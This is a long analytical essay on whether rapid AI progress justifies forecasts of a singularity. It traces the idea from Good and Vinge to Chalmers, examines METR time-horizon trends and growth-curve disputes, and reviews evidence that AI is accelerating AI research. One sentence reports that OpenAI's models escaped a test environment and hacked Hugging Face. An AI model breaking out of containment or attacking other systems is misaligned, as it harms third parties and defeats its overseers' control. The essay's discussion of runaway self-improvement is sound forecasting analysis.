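# From rapid AI progress to a singularity: whether the extrapolation is justified and how to weigh its steps

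## What the singularity claim says and the steps it depends on

The singularity is a point at which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes so fast that people can no longer predict human affairs, or carry them on as before. Most people who expect one argue that AI systems are improving quickly and will soon do the research that produces better AI, which will then do that research better. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it speeds up, it could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-sustaining rise in AI capability, and end in superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some also expect such an AI to have almost unlimited power.

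Each of those claims could be true while the next is false. The meaning of "singularity" has also changed several times since the 1950s, so people who argue about whether one is coming often have different events in mind.

### Where the idea comes from

Histories of the idea usually begin with a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanisław Ulam, which Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which Ulam wrote seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The words are Ulam's paraphrase and do not mention machine intelligence.

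The British statistician Irving John Good introduced the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so by definition such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, and that people would need to make no further inventions, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But the explosion does not follow from the definition. It depends on the empirical assumptions that each machine would be enough of an improvement to keep the series going and that nothing would stop it.

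The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge named the event in a 1983 article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will include creating still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. He observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He also held that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it.

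In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) based the claim on long-run trends. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time was shrinking, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and one year by the time he wrote. He took this as one case of a general law of technology. His version also gives people a different role. In *Reinventing humanity*, he expects them to combine their brain power with their computers' power, so that no machine leaves them behind.

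In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made Good's reasoning stricter by breaking it into three premises that an opponent can deny one at a time. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI of that second kind, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers asserts each premise only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention.

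According to Chalmers, the most crucial assumption in the support for the last premise is the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Diminishing returns could make this thesis false. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the compounded gains would total only about 21%.

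### Four meanings of the word

The oldest meaning is mathematical. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the name refers to the point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. An equation for AI progress that reaches infinity at a definite date has a finite-time singularity, and it stops describing anything real at that date. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule out infinite machines, but replies that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a process that stops well short of infinity could still far surpass human thinking. Kurzweil's curves never reach infinity, and in his account growth merely looks infinite to humans who have not kept up.

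A second meaning is the intelligence explosion that Good described, which Chalmers calls the core sense. It is a causal claim that AI improves AI, and that each improvement helps produce the next.

In the third meaning, the singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Vinge described a point where "our models must be discarded". His 1983 article, quoted by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. Writers disagree about how much people could know about what lies beyond the horizon. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge, argued online over whether people could hope to understand posthuman minds any better than insects understand human society. Kurzweil thinks that people can reason about life after the singularity well enough to make meaningful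 statements about it. The third meaning concerns what observers can know, so it could apply without any superintelligence, as it does in von Neumann's remark. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, combines it with the second meaning, describing a sharp turn at superintelligence after which the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict.

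The last meaning is an all-powerful AI. Müller finds religious undertones in talk of omniscient beings, a "latter day" and immortality, and such language is still in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned against letting a single model become "the machine god", according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. None of the other three meanings includes unlimited power. An AI could improve itself rapidly and still have to wait for factories, permission or experimental results.

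### The declarations of 2026

Several heads of AI companies have announced the singularity, or something close to it. The most careful was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in May 2026 that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports that Hassabis also estimated AI could have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

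Altman went further in a podcast released on July 25. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Max Zahn, who reported the remark in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took it to mean that AI can now improve itself, with progress so rapid that people may find it hard to control fully. Altman himself was vaguer, describing an exponential curve with no single identifiable tipping point, although the word "singularity" refers to a point.

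On November 22, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, wrote on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He had made the same announcement a few weeks earlier. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

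Neither man settled anything under Good's definition. Proving a theorem, however hard, is one intellectual activity, and Good's machine has to excel at all of them. Driving is largely a bodily skill, so a machine could be superintelligent in Good's sense and still drive poorly.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, written in July after Altman's podcast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that as far as he knew none of the executives had said what they meant by the term. He supplied definitions himself and argued that none had been met. People can still switch the machines off, so technology has not passed beyond human control. Humans have not merged with AI through brain interfaces, and the future has not become impossible to look into. For Good's machine, Marcus used a list of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and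 judged that current systems could do at most two. That count predates the Riemann proof and should carry less weight now. His complaint about definitions still applies, since Musk's post in November also didn't say what he meant. Marcus found Hassabis's "foothills" a safer word.

If "singularity" means a horizon, it might be impossible to check a declaration that the singularity has happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares the singularity to a fall into a black hole, in which anyone who crosses the event horizon is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, though everything still seems the same to them.

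### Three shapes of growth

Altman's exponential curve is only one of the shapes fast progress can take. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Kurzweil illustrates it with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on, and by the last square was owed 18 million trillion grains. An S-curve starts the same way, then levels off as it nears a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks towards zero.

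Chalmers gives a well-known example of hyperbolic growth, from a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by its designers, and that the designers are AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings happen before the end of the fourth year. The table shows this sequence next to an exponential curve and an S-curve, each starting at 1 and reaching 2 after two years.

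| Year | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | S-curve (ceiling at 8) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | no finite value |
| 8 | 16 | 6.5 | equation no longer applies |
| 12 | 64 | 7.7 | equation no longer applies |

The hyperbolic column follows the formula 4 ÷ (4 − *t*), where *t* is the year, which divides by zero at year 4. The columns hardly differ for the first two years, so someone with two years of slightly noisy measurements could not tell which curve the data followed. The exponential and the S-curve stay close for two more years. Curves that fit past data well can therefore still differ widely in the later rows.

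Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that each method of computing grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and then a new method takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. A chain of S-curves can look like one long exponential. His claim is stronger than plain exponential growth, because he finds that the growth rate is itself growing, though his curve still has a finite value at every date. Vinge described the opposite case, in which engineers cannot automate the ever more complex work of chip design. Hardware curves would then flatten, and people would get some very powerful machines, a golden age and "an end of progress".

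### The six steps

The argument from today's progress to an all-powerful AI is a chain of steps, and the later steps matter only if the earlier ones have happened. Judging them therefore requires conditional probability, the probability of something given that something else is true. Suppose a traveller has to change trains, and her first train is on time on 80% of days. She catches her connection 90% of the time when the first train is on time, but only 10% of the time when it is late. The first train is on time and she catches the connection on 72% of days (80% times 90%). She also catches it after a late first train on 2% of days, which makes 74% overall. Multiplying 80% by 74% instead of 90% would give 59%, which is too low because the 74% already reflects the days when the first train is late.

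The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Someone may doubt that self-improvement would accelerate because they doubt that AI will take over AI research at all. That doubt belongs to the earlier step. To judge the later step, they have to assume that AI has taken over the research and consider what would follow. These are the six steps.

1. Measured AI capabilities keep rising at about the present rate. The inputs behind recent progress, chiefly computing power, money and research ideas, have to go on growing, and the curve must not yet be near the bend of an S.

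2. The gains carry over to the whole job of AI research. Tests mostly set well-defined tasks with answers that someone can check. A researcher also decides what is worth trying, makes sense of muddled results and learns from last month's mistakes. Bostrom says that working with current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". For step 2 to hold, AI has to get past that first day.

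3. AI takes over that research. Companies have to hand the work over, and it has to go on without people setting the pace. Klainerman's paper marks the distance. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, already improves algorithms, including some that go into training its own underlying model, but it works under human direction. He regards a process that sustains its own improvement as a radically different achievement.

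4. Each improvement then makes the next come sooner. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and better AI has to more than make up for this. If it only just makes up for it, growth stays exponential. If it falls short, the loop slows down, as in Chalmers's series of shrinking gains.

5. This lasts long enough to produce superintelligence. Real acceleration can still run into a limit, such as the supply of chips and electricity or the time that experiments take. For this step to hold, every such limit has to lie beyond the level of superintelligence. Speed alone may also be the wrong kind of gain. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of doggy living, would arrive at any human insight.

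6. Superintelligence brings almost unlimited power. Skill at intellectual work has to turn into control over matter and over people, and no government, rival AI or slow physical process may hold it up for long. Chalmers makes a related point: when one ability explodes, another follows only as far as the two go together, and he thinks that more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

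### The endpoint and the date

How many of these steps must hold depends on the outcome being forecast. For AI to become better than people at most intellectual work, step 1 must hold for long enough, and a broader version of step 2 must hold too, in which the gains carry over to whole jobs in law, accounting and engineering as well as in AI research. This could happen even if steps 3 to 6 all fail, because human researchers could build such a system at an ordinary pace without AI taking over its own development.

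Superintelligence requires more steps, though perhaps not step 4. If AI did all AI research and progress stayed merely exponential, AI could still become superintelligent, only later. An intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence requires steps 1 to 5, and a runaway, all-powerful AI requires all six. Even a strong objection to step 6 therefore does not weaken the more modest forecasts, and evidence for steps 1 and 2 provides little support for step 6. An all-powerful AI would also be better than people at most intellectual work, so by any given date it cannot be more probable than AI that merely meets that standard.

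The declarations of 2026 correspond to different steps. Hassabis's "foothills" remark fits someone who accepts steps 1 and 2 and expects the rest. On Zahn's reading, Altman was announcing that steps 3 and 4 had begun. In his November post, Musk described step 5 as already past.

Singularity claims differ in their dates as well as their endpoints, and both matter. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil has repeatedly claimed that AI will do everything any human can do by 2029, and he puts the singularity at 2045. He uses the same method for both forecasts, but the first could come true and the second fail. Chalmers allowed much more time. In his premises, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Marcus allows that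 superintelligence may arrive one day but says it will most likely not be this decade, which is compatible with Chalmers's view.

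## Extending the trend in AI capabilities

Step 1 holds that measured AI capabilities will keep rising at about the present rate. Most tests can't track progress over many years, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly, and scores on a harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. In March 2025, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem by rating tasks according to how long a skilled person needs to complete them. This put the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2025 on one scale. Much of the argument over step 1 concerns METR's chart of the results.

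### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. It does not measure how long the AI can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

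METR starts from a set of tasks, 228 of them in the version that METR (2026) released in January. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Each AI then tries each task about six times. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, *p*, to the human time in minutes, *t*:

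ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

α and β differ from one AI to the next. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α ÷ β. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷ minutes, or a little over two hours. At an 80% chance, the left side is 1.39, and the same AI's horizon drops to 26 minutes. Anyone quoting a horizon therefore has to give the success rate with it.

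The 50% in a 50% time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

These are some of the January estimates, with their 95% confidence intervals.

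| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

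GPT-5's estimated horizon was more than an hour lower in the earlier version, which used fewer tasks and different testing software. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, as METR had found in 2025. It doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, introduced a new METR set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6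 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is well ahead of the 2019–2025 trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, according to a METR researcher's calculation in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

### What the measure leaves out

The level of any one time horizon is uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only 5 and used estimates for the others. In the November set, most of the human times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the full calculation. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. However, the doubling time changed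 by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time matters more for a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the present pace it shifts the date when AI reaches a given time horizon by about four months. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested and could still affect the slope.

METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve from human time to difficulty, using the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a half-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to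 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve also gave better predictions for tasks left out of the fitting.

This correction mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also computed an ability score for each AI without converting it back into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, so the trend does not depend on that unit. But they warn that difficulty may not keep rising evenly with task length beyond 30 hours, where the old task set stopped. If difficulty levels off again, a modest improvement in the AI would lengthen horizons sharply, and if it rises steeply, horizons would stall even as the AI kept improving. The work-week figure lies in this unexplored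 range.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, which most other critics doubt. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that METR's own ratings of how messy its tasks were averaged 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, mostly of kinds that AI companies train on directly, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lift a model's horizon. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), grants much of this. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

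In November, METR tried to extend its measurements to tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

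The companies' own records of daily work allow a more direct check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used them to estimate the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside the companies. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would reach the chart's levels about a year and a half late, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam found that the gap is growing, which is a more serious problem for the extrapolation.

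How fast the time horizon grows depends on the success rate used to measure it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to just those two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two groups of tasks are thin evidence, but they suggest that AI is completing long real tasks much more often and is not yet much more dependable on short ones.

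### Eight curves and four measures

In April the research group Epoch AI tested which kind of growth best fits the record by fitting eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026).

| Curve | How the score changes |
| --- | --- |
| Straight line | By the same amount every year |
| Two straight lines | One trend for reasoning models, another for all other models |
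| Line with at most one bend | At a steady rate that may change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | At a rate that rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | At a rate that rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | At a rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | At a rate that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | To infinity at a definite date |

Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon as one of the measures. On that scale, a straight line already means a constant doubling time, and the exponential curve means a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The other measures were Epoch AI's own index of many benchmarks, an index of several mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

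A flexible enough curve can fit any past data, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted the results of later models. It fitted the curve to the early models only, measured its prediction errors on the later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines fitted best. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in late 2024. They brought a one-off jump in scores and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI offers two explanations: companies have not aimed recent training at working with so few attempts and no tools, and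 the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate because several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the top-ranked one. It removed data points one at a time, or in small blocks, to see whether the ranking would change, and so kept a set of best curves for each measure. These curves differ least in the short run, as the table in the previous section showed, so a test of six-month forecasts can hardly distinguish them.

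Yet forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on this choice. In one widely used model of AI timelines, changing a single parameter moves the date of the first AI that can take over programming between 2028 and 2050. The parameter sets how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. A METR author points out this sensitivity and adds that there is little data on the parameter.

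None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off.

### The S-curve dispute

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve which levels off fits METR's time-horizon estimates at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025. An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at that point. METR's estimate for the best models was then a little over an hour and a half, so the ceiling would be between three and four hours.

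Ge and colleagues expected a bend because they treat AI capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning added to it, each with its own S-curve. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps rising at a near-exponential pace until the last of them bends, and then flattens. They estimated the bend at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning, and concluded that exponential growth would end unless a new breakthrough followed. This is almost the same picture as Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, except that Kurzweil takes the next curve for granted.

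Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit has a weakness in how it measures error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a doubling from two minutes to four counts as much as one from two hours to four. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, which gives nearly all the weight to the few newest models. Over a short stretch, those points lie close to a straight line, which looks like the middle of an S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their error figures are not directly comparable with those for METR's curve, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, and on that they had a point. METR itself says that with only the left side of an S-curve to go on, small changes in the data can put the ceiling almost anywhere, and it takes this as a reason not to fit one.

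The next models exceeded the supposed ceiling. METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but the paper's 15 data points did not include it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of the paper, and by November the best models had reached a work week.

The diagnosis of base models has held up better than the curve. In November OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict text they have not seen before. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it, they hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. So Ge and colleagues were largely right that base models had stalled, at least at OpenAI. But the stall ended. Base models have been improving since GPT-5.3, and OpenAI has a still better one in-house. (The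 researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the record is partly an artifact of measurement.)

Scott Alexander draws a broader argument from the episode in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" means S-curve). He agrees that every exponential must flatten eventually, but objects to forecasters who expect this to happen right when they make their forecasts. Year after year, the WEO predicted that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing at the same rate. Similarly, each new United Nations projection showed falling birth rates starting to flatten, but they kept falling.

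Alexander picked cases in which people predicted too early that a trend would level off, so we can't infer from them how often that happens. He also gives a counterexample, the airspeed record. It climbed through several generations of engine, each replacing the last as it reached its limits, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company wanted to pay for a faster plane. Extrapolating from the years of fastest growth would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

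### A rule for trends nobody understands

For a trend whose causes are a mystery, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. It follows from one assumption, that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. A trend of age *a* lasts at least *t* more years if that share is at most *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*), and so

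probability of lasting at least *t* more years = *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least another two years is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%.

| Further years | Chance that a 7-year trend lasts that long | Chance for a 3-year trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 75% |
| 2 | 78% | 60% |
| 5 | 58% | 38% |
| 7 | 50% | 30% |
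| 10 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 26% | 13% |

The rule gives reason to doubt both confident predictions that progress is about to stall and forecasts that need the present pace to last for decades. There is a 26% chance that the trend lasts another 20 years, so a forecast that depends on this is probably wrong, even before considering objections to its later steps. The trend will probably last long enough to reach an endpoint two years away.

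The rule's weak spot, shown in the last column, is that someone has to decide when the trend began. AI has been improving since well before 2019, but the doubling time of three to four months dates only from about 2024. Step 1 is about the present rate, so three years is arguably the right age, which lowers the chance of two more years from 78% to 60%. One could equally count from the start of modern computing and get far higher figures. The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to notice a trend when it is at its most spectacular. Alexander offers the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance" and says that understanding the process is better.

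### What drives the trend and how long it can last

Nobody fully understands AI progress, but its inputs are known. Companies buy more computing power, which requires money, chips and electricity. They also train their models on more data and find better algorithms. A forecaster can ask how fast each input has to grow for the trend to continue, and what would stop that growth.

**Computing power and money.** The computing power that goes into leading models has grown three- to fourfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing has historically fallen by about 30% a year. For computing power to keep growing at this pace, spending therefore has to grow 2.1- to 2.8-fold a year, or 19- to 61-fold over four years.

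So far, revenue has grown fast enough to sustain the trend. By Todd's count, the revenue of the leading AI companies apart from Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the speed-up came from Anthropic and may fade now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI, but even OpenAI's three- to fourfold growth was faster than needed. Revenue cannot keep growing this fast for long, because four years of tripling would multiply it by 81, taking a company that earns tens of billions of dollars into the trillions. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in computing power will slow after 2030, when it would cost trillions of dollars, and that AI progress will slow with it.

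In the four months before Todd wrote, the price of renting AI chips rose by 30%, the first sharp increase after years of decline. Even if prices only stopped falling, spending would have to grow as fast as computing power, and the factor by which it must grow over four years would rise to between 81 and 256. Todd thinks prices could rise much further, because a chip that rents for about $2 an hour can run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's level, while an American office worker costs around $50 an hour. Higher prices would attract investment in making more chips, but in the meantime each dollar would buy less progress.

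**Electricity.** *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion from before this year's releases, forecast that the first data-centre sites drawing one gigawatt for a single AI company would appear in 2026. If computing power went on growing 3.5-fold a year and chips became no more efficient, the equivalent site in 2030 would draw 150 gigawatts. If chips instead did twice as much work per watt every two years, the site would still need nearly 40. Companies couldn't get that much power quickly however much they spent, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. Spreading the work over many sites wouldn't reduce the total demand.

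**Data.** The stall in OpenAI's base models shows that a shortage of data, or at least something in the training of base models, can hold back progress. Companies got around the stall with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that pass a check. Those attempts become new data. This works well when a program can check the attempts, and badly when success is vague or takes a long time to judge, as in choosing a research direction. A data shortage is therefore more likely to narrow progress to programming, mathematics and similar fields than to stop it, and a chart built from checkable tasks would barely show that narrowing.

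Algorithms are the hardest input to forecast, because discoveries come at irregular intervals. Both *METR Time Horizons* and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* treat the rapid growth of reinforcement learning as a temporary boost that ends once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power. The former predicted that in 2026 or 2027 horizons would go back to doubling every seven months. By November 2026 they had not, and base models had started improving again. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's recent study of Anthropic found no sign of a serious limit in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though METR has little confidence in that finding. Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, as Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating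 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The inputs thus support a forecast of a few years much better than one of decades, with the first serious strain expected around 2030 as money and power become scarce. How much that matters depends on how long a time horizon is needed. Going from a 40-hour work week to a 2,000-hour work year takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a one-year horizon in mid-2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months tomorrow, AI would reach it in early 2030. So even with a marked slowdown, AI would have a one-year horizon on checkable tasks at about the time the strain begins.

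It is less clear what such an AI could do. The METR author warns that nobody has defined a horizon of months or years well. All the tasks in the old set are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. It is an open question whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who has a manager to turn to or one who works entirely alone.

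## Judging whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Longer time horizons matter most to the singularity argument if they let AI do AI research. Step 2 is that gains on tests carry over to a researcher's whole job, and step 3 is that AI then takes over the job. Neither has happened yet. But AI can speed up research long before it replaces researchers. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that research speeds up substantially before AI fully automates it.

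### Asking the people who use it

People's own reports have been a poor guide to whether AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it.

METR began a second study that August, with 10 of the same developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some people and tasks dropped out of the experiment. The true speed-up could be much higher for those people and tasks than for the ones that stayed.

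In December 2025, a sceptic could still say that nobody had observed AI accelerating AI progress. The best-known controlled experiment had found a slowdown, and the follow-up experiment was failing.

Meanwhile, self-reported gains were growing. In a March 2026 survey at Anthropic, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, if this were literally true, AI would be as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, in meetings and in thinking as well as in coding. Redwood thought this very unlikely. In its May review, METR also gave little weight to an earlier survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report, because of the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it.

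### METR's study of Anthropic

Much better evidence arrived on November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. At Anthropic's invitation, METR staff worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, they saw test results for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, computing budgets, staff surveys and internal documents about work that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

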